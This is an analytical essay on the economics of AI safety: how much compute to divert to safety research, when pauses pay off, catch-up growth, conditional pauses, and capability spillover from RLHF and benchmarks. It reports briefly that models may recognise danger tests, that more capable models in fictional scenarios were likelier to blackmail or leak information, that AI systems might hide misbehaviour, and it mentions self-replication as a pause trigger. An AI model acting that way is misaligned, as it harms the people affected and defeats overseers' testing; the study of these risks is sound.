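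Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, assumed here to be 0.086. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that this value comes from treating the example's safer system as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research continuing at its usual share. To reach the 40% figure, a year of that research must remove about 64% of all later hazard, which lowers H to 0.49. The danger of waiting adds 0.02. The AI Futures Project had described a different policy, so the 0.086 is a guess based on another guess.

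Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which the company covers in the last three months if it goes at full speed.

### Why halving capability research costs four months

If the company cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute, research slows to about 71% of its former speed, because speed scales with the square root of compute. If total compute stayed constant, an 18-month takeoff would then last about 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months.

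Because compute grows, however, research capacity doubles every 12 months. By month t, the full-speed company has done an amount of research proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. At 71% of the speed, the company must continue until

2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2

This gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The slower company does more of its work when it has more chips. The improving models don't change the result, because both companies pass through the same capability levels and get the same help at each one.

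Suppose the company gives the freed 25% to safety research, raising its share from 5% to 30%. Under Gan's formula, in which half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, this speeds up learning by a factor of about 1.7. Over 22.1 months, the company gains as much safety knowledge as in 38 months of ordinary work, compared with 18 months' worth at full speed. If customers gave up the 25% instead, capability would arrive on time and the company would gain about 31 months' worth, so the delay accounts for the other seven.

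### Where the next chip should come from

Taking chips from customers reduces their service during the takeoff period, while taking chips from capability research delays customers' access to better models. Gan values service by the square root of the compute customers use, adjusted for model quality, which rises tenfold over the period.

In the main comparison, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. If all the compute for the extra safety work comes from customers at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2% and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%. Customers lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of their service because the least valuable uses are cut first.

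The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety from that starting point. One unit of service is about two and a half weeks of average service.

| Who gives up the compute | Can customers use the freed chips after the takeoff period? | Cut in cumulative hazard | Units of service lost | Hazard cut per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Makes no difference | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
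| Capability research | Yes | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research | No | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

A point taken from capability research always cuts about 25% more hazard, because the delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous stage. The extra months of exposure offset only part of this gain. The loss from taking the point depends on what happens after the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs half of its chips for capability research.

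If customers can use all those chips, their share rises from 35% to 95% and the value of their service rises by 64%. Each percentage point taken from capability research postpones that increase by about 0.11 months. But some of the chips may not suit customers, because the company may have built or leased them for training. If customers can use no more than their original 45%, the value rises by only 13%, and postponing the increase loses little value.

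Customers and capability research are equally good sources for the next percentage point of safety compute when the jump is 34%, which happens if customers can use 63.5% of all compute afterwards. The point should come from customers if the jump is larger and from capability research if it is smaller.

By these figures, customers lose about 3.4 months of average service from a one-month capability delay if they can use the freed chips, and about 1.9 months if they can't. The loss is more than one month because the delay postpones the time when the company has the most chips and the best models. In return, the delay frees about nine percentage points of compute for safety.

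The service index can be converted roughly into money. At Anthropic's recent revenue of about $68 billion a year, 11.5% of 18 months' sales is about $12 billion. With 14.8% of compute, safety research does 24.5 months' ordinary work in 18 months, a gain of 6.5 months. The cost is therefore about $22 billion per year of safety research gained, at least 12 times the cost of hiring in the 1,000-researcher illustration. It would be higher if revenue grew during the takeoff period.

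### What moves the 63.5% threshold

The threshold depends on unsettled assumptions. In most cases, a threshold of 95% or more means capability research is the cheaper source even if customers can use every freed chip, because safety research keeps at most the other 5%.

| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how many chips customers can use afterwards |
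| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Returns exponent of capability research is 0.3, not 0.5 | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Returns exponent of capability research is 1 | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116% | Capability research |
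| The value of service depends on its fourth root, not its square root | 240% | Capability research |

When capability research already has most of the chips, losing one percentage point slows it less, so delaying it sacrifices little. If most safety learning needs no dedicated chips, extra chips help it little, but a delay still gives all of it more time. If the value customers get from additional chips falls quickly, each further chip they lose is a bigger loss to them. The length of the takeoff period hardly affects the threshold, which is about 61% whether the period lasts nine months or 36.

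Gan finds that once capability research has more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source of compute for extra safety work, whatever customers can use afterwards. According to Anthropic's registration statement, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those accounts, the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research. The company also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, which suggests that it already withholds chips from customers who would pay for them.

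The accounts don't quite settle this, because the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If those made up more than nine percentage points, capability research would fall below 64%. In 2025 at least 62% went elsewhere, just under that threshold. Estimates put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The cheaper source may therefore differ between companies and from year to year.

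### How far the risk falls

Spending a constant 14.8% of compute on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Varying the share over time lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service. The company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts the share to 5% by halfway through the capability range. Safety knowledge gained early protects everything that comes later, and customers lose less early on because the company has fewer chips and weaker models. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

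The table shows what larger sacrifices would achieve when the full-speed risk is 75%. The last two columns also allow cuts to capability research, with the resulting delay in brackets.

| Service customers give up | Customers fund all extra safety | Research cuts allowed, customers can use freed chips | Research cuts allowed, customers can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% (almost none) | 50% (0.5 months) |
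| 34.5% | 36% | 34% (1 month) | 28% (2.3 months) |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% (2.8 months) | 15% (5.1 months) |

If all the computing is taken from customer service, giving up the first 11.5% of service lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points for each 1% lost. The next 23% lowers it by about 0.65 points for each 1%, and the 34.6% after that by less than 0.2 points. At first, accelerating safety research alone works nearly as well as any other option, but the computing needed for each further speedup rises steeply, so delaying capabilities becomes worthwhile too.

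In the model, the best time to delay capability is early. The AI Futures Project disagrees, because it expects AI systems late in the takeoff period to be much more useful for safety research. The companion paper tests this with a 12-month pause in which the chips used for capability research go to safety research. Under the standard assumptions, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. But if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of early knowledge stops applying to the strongest models, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. Starting then cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Even under these assumptions, timing matters less than whether the company pauses at all.

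### What the risk figures leave out

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text. Gan checked all the output, and separate numerical methods confirmed the calculations. These checks can find arithmetic mistakes but can't show that the assumptions are right.

The starting risk has no firm basis. Forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%. The 63.5% threshold is the same at every starting risk, because a lower risk shrinks the benefit of both sources equally. But a lower risk also makes using either source much less worthwhile. From a starting risk of 5%, the well-timed programme lowers the risk by only 2.4 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction from a starting risk of 75%, while customers lose just as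 much service.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If a quarter of the final monthly state risk remained afterwards and then faded as safety knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be about 96%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it only to 85%. If all of it remained, the same share would leave the chance above 99%. The conclusion about who should pay would hardly change, but the programme would add very little safety.

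The main results treat safety and capability research as separate activities, although the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. Anthropic says it plans its compute as one total rather than by workload, so an auditor would have few accounts to check.

Gan tests this assumption by letting each chip used for safety speed up capabilities a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research, an effect called capability spillover. With a constant 14.5% safety share, spillover barely changes the chance of catastrophe, which is 58.7% with it and 58.1% without. But spillover also brings better models to customers sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could use more chips for safety without exceeding the limit on lost service. A regulator who didn't know would leave the risk about 5.4 percentage points higher than necessary.

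The model also leaves out how rivals would respond. It covers one regulated company and limits delay to 12 months, roughly the time China might need to catch up. The main results all involve delays of 5.5 months or less. But a company that cut its capability research while its rivals didn't could lose its lead much sooner than 12 months, so the results fit a rule for all leading companies better than a voluntary cut by one. Even under such a rule, a company might buy more chips to regain its speed, which the model doesn't allow.

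### The productivity of safety research

These calculations depend more on how much safety research reduces danger than on any other unknown. The table varies the productivity of safety research and holds the underlying danger of the models fixed. Even at full speed, the company relies on safety research, so the risk is higher when that research is less productive.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With 14.5% of compute on safety |
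|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| One half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| As assumed | 75% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

Customers lose the same service in every row, but the risk falls by about one percentage point in the first row and about 20 in the last. Productivity therefore greatly affects how much safety the chips provide, but it hardly changes the best way to divide them. Without spillover, a regulator who fixed the shares before knowing the productivity would come within about 0.15 points of the best constant division.

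The productivity of safety research also determines whether a government can keep promises about both risk and delay. In the companion paper, Gan considers a government that promises to keep the hazard below 4.9% a month across all companies and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research must halve that risk nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip on safety research, and the total is 17.2 months. The takeoff period can last at most 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of the assumed level.

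A policy that does keep them puts all compute into safety research for a year. The company then repeats the original 18 months of capability research. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the research that once needed half of its chips needs only an eighth, and safety research gets the rest. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level, and at that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level, it is unclear whether any policy would work. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the total value of their service over five years. Under the programme that brings the risk down to 51%, they lose less than 0.4% over the same period.

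Gan considers a rule that leaves 7.7% of compute for capability research, reserves 25% for safety, and delays the end of the takeoff period by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, since the company would have more chips afterwards and would move through the dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if moving faster made each step more dangerous.

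Better evidence on the productivity of safety research would make it possible to keep the two promises while taking less service from customers. If a government could be sure that this research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a policy of this kind could take as little as 4.1% of five years' service from customers, instead of 13%. Under that policy, the company would spend only the first 7.5 months entirely on safety research. The automated researchers' scores on ten known failures don't provide the evidence a government would need, because nobody knows how much closing a gap on a benchmark reduces the chance of losing control.

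## Side effects that raise or lower the price

A company that stops training for a year may lose only a few months, because it can resume with more chips and new ideas to test. A month of delay may also be more useful shortly before dangerous AI arrives than years earlier. Safety research sometimes speeds up AI capabilities. Each of these effects changes how much a year of delay or safety research improves safety.

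### How much of a pause survives

Catch-up growth, often called overhang, is the faster progress that follows a pause. Gan's takeoff model gives a way to estimate it. Compute doubles every six months in that model, which doubles the speed of capability research every 12 months, and a company at full speed finishes in 18 months. Suppose the company does no capability research for the first 12 months but keeps adding chips. When it resumes, it works twice as fast as it would have at the start, and it must continue until

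2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83

This gives 23.2 months, so a 12-month pause delays the company by only 5.2 months. If a campaign had won the pause at $400 million per expected year of pause, each expected year of actual delay would have cost about $920 million.

The table shows how a 12-month pause fares if compute grows more slowly. In the last column, the pause starts 12 months into the takeoff period, when only six months of work remain to be sped up.

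| Compute doubles every | Delay if the pause comes at the start | Delay if the pause comes after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 12 months | 7.6 months | 10.3 months |
| 30 months | 9.9 months | 11.2 months |
| Never | 12 months | 12 months |

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in a 2023 forum debate, warned that most proposals would stop training but not research on better chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, the rate in the 30-month row. At that rate, a one-year pause would still delay capabilities by most of a year. The six-month row applies only if companies also spend more on chips every year, and they would have less reason to do so if they couldn't train new models.

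A long pause could create a different problem by making the takeoff more sudden. In the 30-month case, a ten-year pause would delay the end of the takeoff period by 8.9 years but shorten the period from 18 months to less than five. Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps like this, because researchers would have little time to notice and correct a problem.

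No government has paused frontier AI, so nobody has measured catch-up growth directly. The nearest evidence is Amodei's forecast that Anthropic's smaller projects will recover some, but far from all, of the time lost to its six-week delay. The 5.2-month figure is probably too low, since it assumes that a company can use four times as many chips effectively on the day it resumes. But it also leaves out ideas that researchers develop during the pause, which would speed up recovery.

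Christiano (2023), who worked on early language models at OpenAI, expects that if AI is slowed by making it less useful, catch-up growth will cancel most of the benefit. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says he would rather the first transformative models cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because low spending leaves room for a sudden increase. This concern is greatest when money and chips can return quickly after the pause, which the hardwired pause would prevent.

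### Early and late delay

In 2023 a forum commenter wrote that faster progress breaks even if it loses the world a year now but later gives back half a year, when time is worth twice as much. The commenter thought that safety work becomes far more useful near the danger, and that most of the community's work so far was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe.

The same calculation applies to a pause. In the six-month row of the table, pausing at the start gains 12 early months but shortens the takeoff period by 6.8 months. The pause does net harm if the later months are worth more than about 1.8 times as much as the early ones. Pausing after 12 months shortens the rest of the period by only 2.7 months, so it does net harm only if the final months are worth more than 4.4 times as much as the paused ones.

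Later months could be worth more partly because the field is growing. If the number of technical researchers keeps rising by 21% a year, a year's delay five years from now would give 2.6 times as many researchers an extra year as a delay today. At a returns exponent of 0.5, they would do about 1.6 times as much work. Better models would have to make up the difference for late years to be worth double. Christiano expects them to, because researchers can study realistic examples of deception and other failures in systems closer to posing a risk.

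The speed of capabilities progress matters as well as its timing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. Intense competition also pushes companies to assign people and AI systems to capabilities instead of safety.

Gan's standard case, in which a pause works best at the start, assumes that lessons from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones.

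Another forum reader complained that the phrase "buying time" doesn't distinguish time gained early from time gained late. A cautious company that slows down now may use up the lead it would need for a pause near the end. Standards and agreements made now could secure time later, when it may be worth more.

### A two-year pause at the right moment

One participant in a 2025 forum exchange put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 30%, and thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut it to around 15–20%. The pause would start when AI systems could do all the safety work. Companies could still sell existing systems and train cheaper or faster ones, but they couldn't make more generally capable ones.

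Without a pause, only a few months might pass between the full automation of AI research and the arrival of systems far more capable than people. Safety might get about 7% of the effort in those months. With the pause, safety might get 70% for two years, about ten times the effort for ten times as long. Under the 2024 essay's formula, which multiplies time by the square root of the number of experts, that would produce about 32 times as much progress.

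The participant gave no such formula, saying only that most guesses about returns would imply a decent reduction in risk. Much of the gain also depends on companies moving most of their research to safety. If safety's share stayed at 7%, the same formula would give only ten times the progress. The participant saw no need to slow down if the step from automated AI research to vastly superhuman systems would take much longer than 2.5 years anyway.

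The participant also estimated what the pause would be worth to people alive now. They judged a takeover to be about as bad as 60% of those people dying, and a year's delay about as bad as 0.5% dying. By these estimates, a two-year pause would do as much harm as 1% of them dying and prevent as much harm as 6–9% dying.

An opponent in the exchange put the risk of extinction from AI within 30 years at about 4%. At the same cost per year of delay, a two-year pause would have to cut that risk by a quarter to break even. The opponent doubted that even a one-year pause would reduce the risk meaningfully, because safety research depends on feedback from new systems and their use in the world. The opponent also worried that enforcing a pause would concentrate power. The first participant expected a slowdown to make power less concentrated, since a fast takeoff would leave everyone else little time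 to react.

### Does safety research stall without new models?

Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment researchers make progress by trying a method on a model, seeing how it fails and correcting it. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She compared this with the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and turned to theory. She thought the results were of little use and sometimes misleading.

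That comparison is less convincing now, because researchers would keep the models they already have. The field has also moved away from theory. A participant in the 2025 exchange looked at LessWrong's 32 highest-rated AI posts from 2024 and found that roughly seven were empirical research and none were theoretical.

One reader also disputed Belrose's confidence about GPT-4, replying that it had learned in training to play a pleasant character, which didn't show that it had adopted the goals its makers intended. Belrose answered that this was a question of how behaviour carries over to new situations, and that the evidence so far was encouraging. The Hugging Face break-in has since given researchers at least one serious failure to study during a pause.

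In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) rejected the idea that safety researchers need to advance capabilities. They argued that existing systems offered plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that other people would build stronger systems anyway. Only the first argument still holds during a pause.

Another reply to Belrose's argument is that governments can lift the pause and let capabilities rise slowly if researchers find they need stronger models, but that works only if governments can agree to lift it.

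Belrose's objection is most persuasive against long pauses, because researchers will eventually learn most of what they can from existing models. If, to use invented numbers, safety research continued at full speed for the first year of a pause and at half speed for the second, the two years would provide 18 months of research. A year of margin would then require 16 months of delay, a third more than it seemed to.

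She would have opposed an effective global pause even if research had continued. She put the chance that a pause would lead to tyranny at 30–40%, and the chance of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. Someone who thought alignment failure was as likely as tyranny could accept all her other claims and still want a pause.

### Pauses with a trigger

Another participant in the 2023 debate proposed a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model reached a set level of danger. For example, testers could measure whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. Once the model completed 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to pause until the developer could show that the danger wouldn't follow.

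This would give researchers stronger models to study during the pause. It should also meet less opposition, because companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. The participant expected that clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the will to pause, which could make the pause last longer.

However, a conditional pause is harder to explain than a simple ban and easier for companies to game. The trigger could also fail if models recognise the test. Another participant warned that an international version would need years of preparation. Arms control treaties between two countries have taken three to four years to negotiate, and climate treaties a decade or more, so governments would have to start talks long before any model came close to the threshold.

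Catch-up growth favours the conditional pause. Suppose a $20 million campaign can raise the chance of an immediate one-year pause by 5 percentage points, or the chance of a conditional one by 10 points because fewer companies oppose it. If the trigger has a 50% chance of being reached, either campaign buys an expected 0.05 years of pausing, which is $400 million per expected year before accounting for catch-up growth.

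If the immediate pause comes at the start of the takeoff period and the conditional one 12 months in, their delays in the six-month row are 5.2 and 9.3 months. Each expected year of actual delay then costs about $920 million with the immediate pause and $520 million with the conditional one. The odds used here are invented, and the conditional pause loses its advantage if its trigger has less than about a 28% chance of being reached.

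### Human feedback and the commercial boom

The best-known dispute about capability spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, partly because he thought researchers needed a basic way to train models on human judgment before they could tackle harder alignment problems.

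Hendrycks and Mazeika use RLHF as an example of safety work that also improves capabilities. People prefer smarter answers, so training a model on their preferences can make it more capable in general. This makes it a more useful product, which attracts customers and investment.

A commenter called Oliver argued that work on RLHF had done serious harm. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He doubted that anyone else would have done the same thing soon, because the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded.

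Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He argued that training on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well, and that the public would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, less than four months after ChatGPT. He also thought the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have used RLHF or something equally good without his work.

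This makes a large acceleration from RLHF less likely, because finding an idea early can bring AI forward by no more than the time someone else would have taken to find it. But Christiano is defending his own work, and neither he nor Oliver measured the effect. $10 billion is about 13 days of private AI investment in America at the 2025 rate, but it would have been a far larger share of investment in 2022, when the industry was much smaller.

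Whether RLHF research was worth doing depends on how much it sped up dangerous AI. The field had about 300 technical safety researchers in 2022, so it would lose about 2.5 researcher-years if dangerous AI arrived three days sooner, and 75 if it arrived three months sooner. RLHF would easily be worth the three-day loss if it helped later alignment work at all, but the three-month loss would be much harder to justify.

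Christiano also argued that trying to slow AI by keeping it bad at following instructions is unwise, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resist new taxes. One reader suggested as a compromise that safety researchers could leave RLHF to companies, which will develop it anyway to sell their products, and work on the failures it won't fix.

### Telling safety gains from capability gains

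Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers measure how much their methods improve both a safety score and general performance, and favour those that improve safety without making models more capable. This needs safety scores that don't simply rise as models become more capable.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues found that many supposed safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A company could then report progress on safety when it had mostly built a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

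The choice of scoring method can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the results correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often models recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16.

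The benchmark's official score has a different flaw. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested on it. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, models with more general knowledge were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. Spillover might make models less safe in that respect even if most benchmark scores improved.

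A donor can also measure a project's effect on capabilities more reliably than its effect on safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tend to rank models in a similar order, while those for the same safety concept often don't. For refusals, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently close to zero or negative. The benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, because a concept like bias may cover several different things.

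This could become a bigger problem as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation may speed up capabilities more than safety because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent feared that forecasting capabilities could also enable advances that offset its safety benefits.

Researchers could at least state the danger openly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether their methods would help people misuse AI. A similar assessment could cover whether a method would speed up capabilities, though researchers would have an obvious reason to understate the effect.

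### How spillover can cancel the gain

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models what happens when part of the money for safety research speeds up capabilities instead. An intermediary arranges deals between AI companies, charges them a fee for the acceleration this causes, and spends the fees on alignment research. If ρ is the share of that research which advances capabilities, then

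gain in safety = α × (1 − ρ) × funding

gain in capabilities = κ × ρ × funding

Here ρ is the share of spending that leaks into capabilities, α is how far a dollar advances safety, and κ is how far a leaked dollar advances capabilities. If both gains are converted into months, the research widens the margin only while ρ is below α/(α + κ). Above that limit, a bigger budget narrows the margin. If a leaked dollar advances capabilities four times as far as a dollar advances safety, the limit is 20%.

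Ordinary spillover into capabilities is probably far too small to cancel a safety researcher's contribution to safety. With 18 capability staff for every technical safety researcher, each safety researcher would have to do the capability work of 18 people to cancel it.

A single commercially valuable discovery could still do that for a whole portfolio. Suppose a donor spends $500 million on ten projects, and each one brings safety research forward by a month. Nine of them do nothing for capabilities, but companies use the tenth to build much better products, which brings dangerous AI forward by ten months:

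10 months of safety research gained − 10 months of AI brought forward = 0

If the tenth project brings AI forward by only three months, the margin still grows by seven months, and the price rises from $600 million to about $860 million per year gained. A donor could avoid much of this risk by focusing its review on the few projects that companies would most like to use. Companies might have funded those projects anyway, in which case the donor's money added little to either safety or capabilities.
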